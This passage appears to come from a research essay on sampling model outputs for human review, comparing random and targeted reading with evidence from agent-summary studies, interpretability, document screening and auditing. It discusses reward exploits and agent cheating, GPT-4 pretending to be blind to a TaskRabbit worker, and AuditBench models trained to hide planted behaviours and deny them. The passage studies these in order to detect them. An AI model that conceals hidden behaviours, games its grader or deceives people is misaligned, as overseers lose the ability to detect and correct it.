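More variety wasn't always better. The video with one clip of each kind was longer than the balanced ones but did much worse. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused people and that too many of its clips showed rare or difficult moments.

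Clips of bad moments (minima) still helped people judge how well the high-vision agent performed. A separate measure compared people's ratings of each agent with its own results, with 0 as a perfect match. Ratings of the high-vision agent were much more accurate after people saw minima (0.48) than after they saw maxima (0.95), which hid a real weakness.

A failure can also occur far from its cause, as it did with the fear-water agent. The agent could cross the road but wouldn't jump onto the logs, and it usually died when a car hit it after it had reached the grass beside the river. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was the logs. Someone reading the last page of a failed transcript could make the same mistake.

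### Showing where two agents differ

Defenders of selected examples can point to HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks the moments when an agent's decision matters most. It uses Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total future reward from each possible action. In a later version, the importance of a situation s is

importance(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

Targeted examples can improve a viewer's judgment. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects clips of moments when an agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its predicted reward. People judged agents' abilities better from these clips than from baseline summaries, and better still when the method also favored variety.

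The method is less suited to comparing two good agents. The same moments may be important for both, and both may act identically in them, so their videos look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that looks for the differences directly. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the program also checks which action the second agent would take. When the two agents' actions differ, the second agent plays alone for a few steps while the program records what happens. The program then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement, and that agent follows the leader until the next disagreement. Afterward the agents swap roles.

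This produces far more disagreements than anyone can watch, and many are trivial, such as passing a car on the left instead of the right. The program therefore ranks them by where they lead. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and defines V(s) as the sum of the two agents' valuations of situation s. The importance of a disagreement is

importance = |V(leader's last situation) − V(second agent's last situation)|

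The five highest-ranked disagreements that don't overlap too much go into the video.

In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better Frogger agent in each of three pairs. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos did much better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, and the difference was statistically significant for all three pairs. The best agent scored about twice as much as either of the others, but viewers of its HIGHLIGHTS video worried that it was "very indecisive", apparently because a single clip showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs.

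The gain from DISAGREEMENTS over HIGHLIGHTS may not come entirely from choosing better moments. DISAGREEMENTS also showed both agents together in the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS gave each agent its own video. A test that showed both agents together in randomly chosen situations would separate the two effects. Even so, the result supports reading matched pairs instead of two separate batches.

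The second experiment had mixed results. In it, 45 people watched agents drive on a simulated highway and judged which agent had more of some trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to be misleading. One agent was trained to keep its distance and the other to prefer the bottom lane, but the HIGHLIGHTS video showed the first agent only in the bottom lane. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly. Its clips showed an agent with no traffic in its lane, which let it drive fast and made it look less careful about distance than it was. With only five clips, either method can pick an unrepresentative set by chance.

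A disagreement also doesn't show which agent is better. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two self-driving cars that have to merge into another lane. One slows down and merges behind the car already there, and the other speeds up and merges in front. Both may drive competently but weigh speed and safety differently. The researchers attribute a disagreement to preference only if both agents are confident in their choices and place about equal value on the starting situation and on their own outcomes. A person comparing outputs from two checkpoints has no such test, and could mistake a change of style for a loss of ability.

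### Confidence and accuracy

Misleading examples would be less dangerous if people felt unsure after seeing them, but in the Frogger study, confidence depended little on the choice of clips (p = 0.047, above the researchers' 1% threshold for significance). Viewers were most confident after the single sequence and least confident after the video with one clip of each kind. Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence in either of their experiments, even though one group in the first was much better at picking the stronger agent. These studies were small enough to miss modest differences, but they give no reason to trust how certain a reader feels.

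The more recent *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested written summaries. It had GPT-4 Turbo read descriptions of 50 episodes per agent and summarize how the agent behaved. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos. One praised the text because the video left the interpretation to the viewer. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats on any of three questions. Those with the written summary were significantly more confident on one of the three.

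### Patterns that appear only at the top

An older finding from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, suggests that examples chosen because they score highest can mislead readers. Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a shared theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels had characters pulling a document or a business card out of a bag or pocket. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have come away with a convincing explanation of the neuron that was wrong or at least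 badly incomplete.

To test how often this happens, the researchers had annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that scored highest on an arbitrary combination of neurons, so a clear theme among the top ten was poor evidence that a neuron represented that theme. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

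Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are often neighbors that share a topic. Each collection also covers only a small part of the language, so the most extreme sentences differ between collections. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since annotators varied widely in how readily they saw patterns.

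The same thing could happen with outputs sorted by reward or length. If the 60 longest rollouts all discuss tax law, the model may not tend to ramble about taxes; one long task may just have involved them. Checking for the theme in ordinary outputs and with a second set of prompts would help settle this. Using varied text from the start is a partial remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its varied data may avoid the illusion, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all come from one kind of text.

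### From game clips to language models

The closest test with language models examined what people conclude from a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of tasks.

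People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so they don't generalize from everything they see. A statistical model fitted to the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). If this also holds for longer outputs, a batch of the lowest-reward rollouts will affect a reader's opinion more than an equally one-sided batch of successes.

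Correct answers can also mislead people. Some people saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models when mistakes have serious consequences. But the models differ in that setting by only about one percentage point, and they are all old. The study also didn't compare ways of choosing which answers to show people.

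The best examples for one reader or task may be poor for another, depending on how people reason from them. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), 147 people studied examples of an agent's decisions and predicted what it would do in new situations. One set of examples suited people who copy the action from the most similar case, and the other suited people who try to infer the agent's goal. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where most people looked for similar cases, they predicted correctly 45% of the time with the first set and 33% with the second. (Guessing would give 25%.) In a simple navigation task, people did about as well with either set, at 38% and 37%.

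The general warning from the game studies probably applies to language models too, because people are still judging a whole system from a few chosen examples, but the sizes of the effects probably don't carry over. The Frogger viewers were paid volunteers who saw about 20 seconds of each agent, with the score hidden, and didn't know how the clips had been picked. A researcher who sorts rollouts by reward knows exactly how the batch was picked, can read whole transcripts and can check the average reward. But a language model does far more kinds of things than a Frogger agent, so a small batch covers less of its behavior. In the Diplomacy study, even true descriptions of how a model had changed made some judgments worse. No experiment seems to have given different groups random and targeted outputs from the same language model and compared their beliefs with its true behavior.

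People who see the examples later, in a report, talk or news story, are more like the Frogger viewers. They see three or four transcripts and usually don't know how many others there were.

### Labeling the examples

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest telling viewers what the clips are meant to show and adding figures on overall performance. Summerfield and colleagues want examples to come with information on how often the behavior occurred and in what circumstances. They cite a story in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

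For an exploit from the invented run, a good label might be "One of 18 exploits found among the 60 highest-reward rollouts, out of 10,000." From that one line, readers can work out that at least 18 of the 10,000 rollouts contain the exploit, so the prevalence is at least 0.18%. The 60 readings don't provide an upper limit, because nobody has looked at the other 9,940 rollouts. Without the label, a reader of the transcript learns only that the exploit happened once.

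Outputs selected by other rules need labels too. The label on a flagged transcript should state the scanner's question, and the label on a matched pair should say whether the reader picked it at random or because the two outputs differed most. Amplified outputs need a label most, since neither checkpoint produced them. None of these studies tested whether labels correct a false impression, and readers may well remember vivid examples anyway. Labels are still needed, because a prevalence figure should never come from a targeted batch without reweighting, and nobody else can check this without them.

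## How to divide a limited amount of reading

Each output that someone reads because of its high reward or odd length takes the place of one that could have been drawn at random. The more confident a reader is about where faults will show up, the more outputs it makes sense to choose by those signals. But the reader starts out knowing little about the faults.

Four properties of a behavior largely decide which rules can find it.

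| Rule | How common must the behavior be? | Must it affect the reward? | Must one output be enough to recognize it? | Must it have changed in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | About 5% or more, for 60 readings | No | Yes | No |
| Highest and lowest reward | Can be rare | Yes, strongly | Yes | No |
| Length or format | Can be rare | No, but it must make the output look unusual | Yes | No |
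| Sudden change in reward | Common enough to move the average | Yes, or spread alongside something that does | No | Yes, quickly |
| Matched pairs | At least several percent in one checkpoint | No | No | Yes |
| Scanner | Can be very rare | No | Usually, and someone must be able to describe it | No |

None of these rules is well suited to finding a rare behavior that doesn't affect the reward, looks ordinary in a single output, and was already present before training.

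### A mixed batch of 60

Suppose the reader of the invented run draws 25 rollouts at random from all 10,000, 15 from the 100 highest rewards, 10 from the 1,000 lowest and 10 from the 100 longest. If a behavior appears in a share q_j of group j, and the reader draws n_j rollouts from that group, the chance of drawing at least one case is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q_1)^n_1 × (1 − q_2)^n_2 × …

The 25 random draws all miss C, the correct work that the grader marks wrong, with probability 0.98^25, or 0.60. The 10 low-reward draws all miss it with probability 0.8^10, or 0.11. The whole batch therefore has about a 6% chance of missing C and a 94% chance of including it.

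The example favors targeting because faults B, C and D occur in the rollouts that the chosen signals pick out. To include a fault that these signals miss, we can add a sixth, F, which affects 200 rollouts with ordinary rewards and lengths. The table compares the mixed batch with a purely random one and with a purely targeted one, which takes 20 rollouts from each of the three extreme groups.

| | 60 random | Mixed batch | 60 targeted |
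|---|---|---|---|
| A, verbal tic | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| B, exploit | 17% | over 99% | over 99% |
| C, correct work marked wrong | 70% | 94% | 99% |
| D, endless repetition | 26% | over 99% | over 99% |
| E, harmful reply | 0.6% | 0.25% | 0% |
| F, fault that matches no signal | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Prevalence still plausible after no sightings among the random draws | 5% | 11% | no limit |

The tic is equally common everywhere, so it has the same chance of turning up in each of the three batches (though the reader will probably still overlook it). Targeting makes a fault harder to find only if the fault is less common in the chosen groups than elsewhere, as E and F are. It also makes measurement worse, because only 25 readings in the mixed batch represent the whole run.

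Even with a good signal, reading more outputs from the same group has diminishing returns. A 95% chance of catching B would take nine draws from the highest-reward outputs. The same chance would take 14 draws from the lowest-reward outputs for C and five from the longest outputs for D. These 28 readings would leave 32 for random outputs. Nobody knows in advance how common B, C and D are in each group, but the arithmetic favors small batches from several suspicious groups over one large batch from a single group.

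A reader who wants to estimate prevalence should divide the budget differently. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in groups where a model's judgments already predict people's ratings well. This saves the most work when the model is reliable on some groups but not others, and the reliable groups make up most of the collection.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, split their reading between transcripts a scanner had flagged and transcripts it hadn't, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark. They then weighted the results to estimate rates for the whole collection. They did this partly because they wanted 100 confirmed flaws to measure how many their scanners caught. If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, finding 100 by reading at random takes about 1,000 transcripts.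 They still fell short of 100, which left wide margins of error. Their reviewers could also see the scanner's output, which may have influenced their own judgments.

Ruling out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts is a simpler task, and Mohl and colleagues say it takes about 75 human readings that don't find the flaw. This figure is the rule of three adjusted for reviewers who miss one case in five. By that standard, 60 random readings are slightly too few, and 25 are far too few.

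### Reading in rounds

The reader can decide some of the division along the way. A sensible order is to read random outputs first, name the patterns that turn up, look for more outputs that show them, and then return to random outputs.

In the invented run, the reader might start with 20 random rollouts and write a short note on each. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is a case of C. If so, the reader might write "right answer, no credit" and draw ten more rollouts from the lowest rewards, where about two should show the same fault. Comparing the cases may reveal the cause, for instance that the grader rejects any answer with a unit after the number. A program can then search all 10,000 rollouts for that pattern, and the reader can use the remaining 30 readings for other signals and for random rollouts that the search didn't match.

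Husain and Shankar describe a partly automated version of this, borrowed from active learning, in which a program asks a person to label the examples that would help it most. In Shankar's demonstration, a coding agent clusters the transcripts and picks some from each cluster for a person to annotate. After each new annotation, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar cases or different failures.

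Some evidence suggests that using earlier labels to choose each new example saves work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) used a program to look for groups of related errors in a model that classifies toxic comments, such as errors on comments about one demographic group. For several groups, labeling the cases where the program was least certain gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined those groups beforehand, so the experiment tested how quickly a program can learn which errors belong to a known group, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

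Each round also involves a choice between confirming a known fault and looking for a new one. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which automates the search for a model's weaknesses, aims to find many distinct kinds of failure within a fixed number of tests while collecting enough cases of each to support the finding. For a person who can read 60 outputs, two or three clear cases of an exploit are probably enough, and a scanner can then look for other cases of it.

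Following up on early finds can also crowd out everything else. One method in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using models to annotate text, guards against this. It mainly sends people texts it predicts a model has labeled wrongly, but picks 10% uniformly at random for stability. Every text therefore keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under random selection, so correcting the estimate never requires a weight above 10. But 10% is very little for discovery, since six random readings out of 60 would have only an 11% chance of including F.

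### When to stop

Researchers who interview people have long faced a similar problem, since they can't know what the next interview would add. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turn it into a ratio:

new information = new themes in the latest run of interviews / themes found in the first few interviews

The tests used four to six interviews for the ratio's denominator and runs of two or three for its numerator. The researcher stops when the ratio is at most 5%, or zero under the stricter version.

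A reader of outputs could use the same rule with larger numbers, because one output usually contains less than an interview. Suppose the first 20 random outputs show eight kinds of behavior worth noting. If the next ten show one more, the ratio is 12.5% and the reader continues. If they show nothing new, the reader stops. (With only eight kinds in the denominator, the two thresholds amount to the same thing.)

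A short run of outputs with nothing new is weak evidence that the rule has stopped the reading at the right point. Ten random outputs with nothing new are compatible with undiscovered faults in as many as 26% of all outputs. The limit is higher for someone who checks after every output and stops at the first such run, because each check is another chance for a run to occur by luck. The rule also counts a harmless quirk and a dangerous reply as one new kind each, and a reader who followed it would nearly always stop before finding E. Guest and colleagues themselves say that meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that nothing remains to be found.

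Tests on document screening show how often such rules fail. People who review medical research search thousands of titles and abstracts for relevant studies, and some use software that puts the most likely ones first. They often stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) simulated this on 21 collections whose relevant studies were already known. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the work on average, but in 39% of cases it found less than 95% of the relevant studies, which was the goal.

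More recent simulations have not produced a better universal cutoff. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings on five collections. The longest stretch of irrelevant records between two relevant ones averaged 2% of one collection and 31% of another. A cutoff long enough for the second collection would waste a lot of reading on the first. In *The SAFE procedure*, Boetje and van de Schoot (2024) combine a cutoff of this kind with a minimum share of the collection that the reviewer must screen. This is more cautious, but the reviewer still has to choose both numbers.

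Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose switching from targeted reading to a random sample of whatever remains, and stopping only when a statistical test rules out having missed too many targets. This version missed the 95% goal in only 3.3% of cases, but it saved just 15% of the work. The test requires more reading when targets are rare. In one collection, the software had found 45 of 47 relevant studies with 5,029 records left, and the reviewer then had to rule out three or more relevant studies among those records. That would require a random sample of about 63% of them, or nearly 3,200 records, with no relevant studies in it.

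Sixty readings are far too few for that kind of proof. A reader will usually run out of readings first, so a stopping rule is more useful for deciding when to switch from one group of outputs to another. It still makes sense to end with random outputs, because finding nothing new in the longest rollouts isn't evidence about the others.

### Direct comparisons

The largest early comparison of targeted and random selection comes from law. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for those relevant to the other side's request. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, simulated eight such searches, in which 0.25% to 3.9% of the documents were relevant.

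The targeted method started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. A simulated reviewer labeled them, and a program trained on the labels ranked the rest. The reviewer then labeled the top 1,000, and the cycle repeated. In the random method, the program was trained only on randomly chosen documents, and the reviewer then worked down its final ranking. Both methods therefore ended with targeted reading, but they differed in how the training documents were chosen.

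The targeted method needed 4,000 to 18,000 readings to find 75% of the relevant documents. The random method needed 7,000 to 99,000, even though Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to give it the best possible number of training documents. On individual searches, the random method needed between just under 2 and about 16 times as many readings as the targeted method.

Another experiment started the targeted method with 1,000 random documents instead of the keyword results. In seven of the eight searches, this worked about as well or slightly worse. In the eighth, only two of the first 1,000 documents were relevant, which gave the program too little to learn from. The reviewer had to read 637,000 documents to find 75% of the relevant ones, compared with 6,000 after a keyword search.

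Cormack and Grossman argue that random samples can lead the program to miss some kinds of relevant document, the same objection that supporters of random selection raise against hand-picked examples. In their hypothetical collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, 1% of each type is relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, quite possibly none of them relevant, and the program might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. This is a fair point about rare types, but a lawyer begins with a written request that defines relevance. Someone exploring a training run has no such request, so they may have no keyword to search for.

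Past failures can help a reader decide where to start. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The finished agents rarely failed, so the researchers collected failures from earlier, weaker versions and trained a network to predict which starting conditions were risky. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 5 episodes for the driver and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 when starting conditions were chosen at random.

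Simply replaying the conditions that caused earlier failures also helped with the humanoid, but for one agent it found nothing, because training had fixed those particular cases without fixing the weakness. The predictor has a related limit, since it assumes that strong agents fail in much the same ways as weak ones. A reader could similarly start with prompts on which an earlier checkpoint misbehaved. That could reveal an old fault that has become rare, but not an exploit that only the latest checkpoint has learned.

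Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside targeted ones in case the targeting is poor. This takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. Similarly, someone who alternates between random and targeted outputs will need to read at most about twice as many to find a fault as they would using only the better method. An even split is therefore a reasonable default for a reader who doesn't know how much to trust a signal, and the mixed batch is close to an even split.

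The closest test on language-model agents is by Zhong and colleagues, who found cheating much sooner by comparing groups than by reading at random. They also tried a standard clustering method that looks for actions unlike those of the other groups, and used the known answers to choose its best setting. It beat random selection on two collections, but on the third it took an average of 87 actions to reach the first case, compared with 29 at random. Their own method took 31 on that collection when they left out the short summaries of each action. A plausible signal can therefore do worse than random selection, which is another reason not to rely on one signal to choose everything you read.

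### Testing the rules on models with planted behaviors

These experiments all measured how quickly a sampling rule reached something the researchers could define, but didn't test whether a person who didn't know what to look for would recognize it. Models with planted behaviors could help test this, because the experimenter can check whether readers notice a behavior they weren't told about.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. A language model acting as investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if any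 guess was right.

Sheshadri and colleagues had Petri, an automated auditing tool, hold conversations with each model based on 106 scenarios, and kept the 50 transcripts that it scored as most concerning and bizarre. Investigators with access to these transcripts succeeded in 30.9% of audits, compared with 35.5% for those who could only chat with the model. Investigators with transcripts identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the chat-only group, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60. Those who read the transcript summaries asked the model about a third as many questions and used many of them to follow Petri's leads. No investigators received 50 random transcripts, so the result can't separate the effect of the selection from that of having transcripts at all. The researchers partly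 blame the scenarios, which covered a fairly narrow range of situations.

A test of reading rules could start from the same models. For each one, the experimenter would generate 10,000 outputs and have a judge that knows the planted behavior label them all, which gives the true prevalence. One planted behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, would never appear in ordinary conversations, so no rule could select examples of it. The experimenter would have to mix in prompts that could elicit it, at a known, low rate.

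Each reader would then get 60 outputs chosen by one rule and couldn't question the model. They would make ten guesses about its behavior and estimate how common each suspected behavior is. The rules could include random reading, unusual length, matched pairs with the original Llama model, a scanner and a mixed batch. Choosing outputs by reward is harder to test, because these models didn't learn their behaviors through reinforcement learning. A separate reward model could score the outputs, but only as a rough substitute. Reading outputs from around a jump in reward would require a new training run with a reward to plot.

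*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a medical study of which patients' records clinicians should check, gave every selection rule the same number of patients per round to isolate the effect of the rule. It also included an "oracle" that picked only patients whose records contained an error. A similar oracle in the reading experiment would select 60 outputs that all show the planted behavior. If readers still couldn't name the behavior, the problem would be recognition, which no selection rule could solve. Some readers should also get outputs from a model with nothing planted, to show how often people report behaviors that aren't there.

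The experiment would be large but feasible. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 35% to 50% takes about 170 audits per rule, or three readers for each of the 56 models. At 400 words per output, that is about 270 hours of reading per rule. Language models could do a cheaper first round, though they may miss different things than people do.

The results might overstate how well every rule works. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. Llama also has quirks that nobody planted, so a reader who correctly spotted one would get no credit unless the experimenter checked apparently wrong guesses against the outputs.
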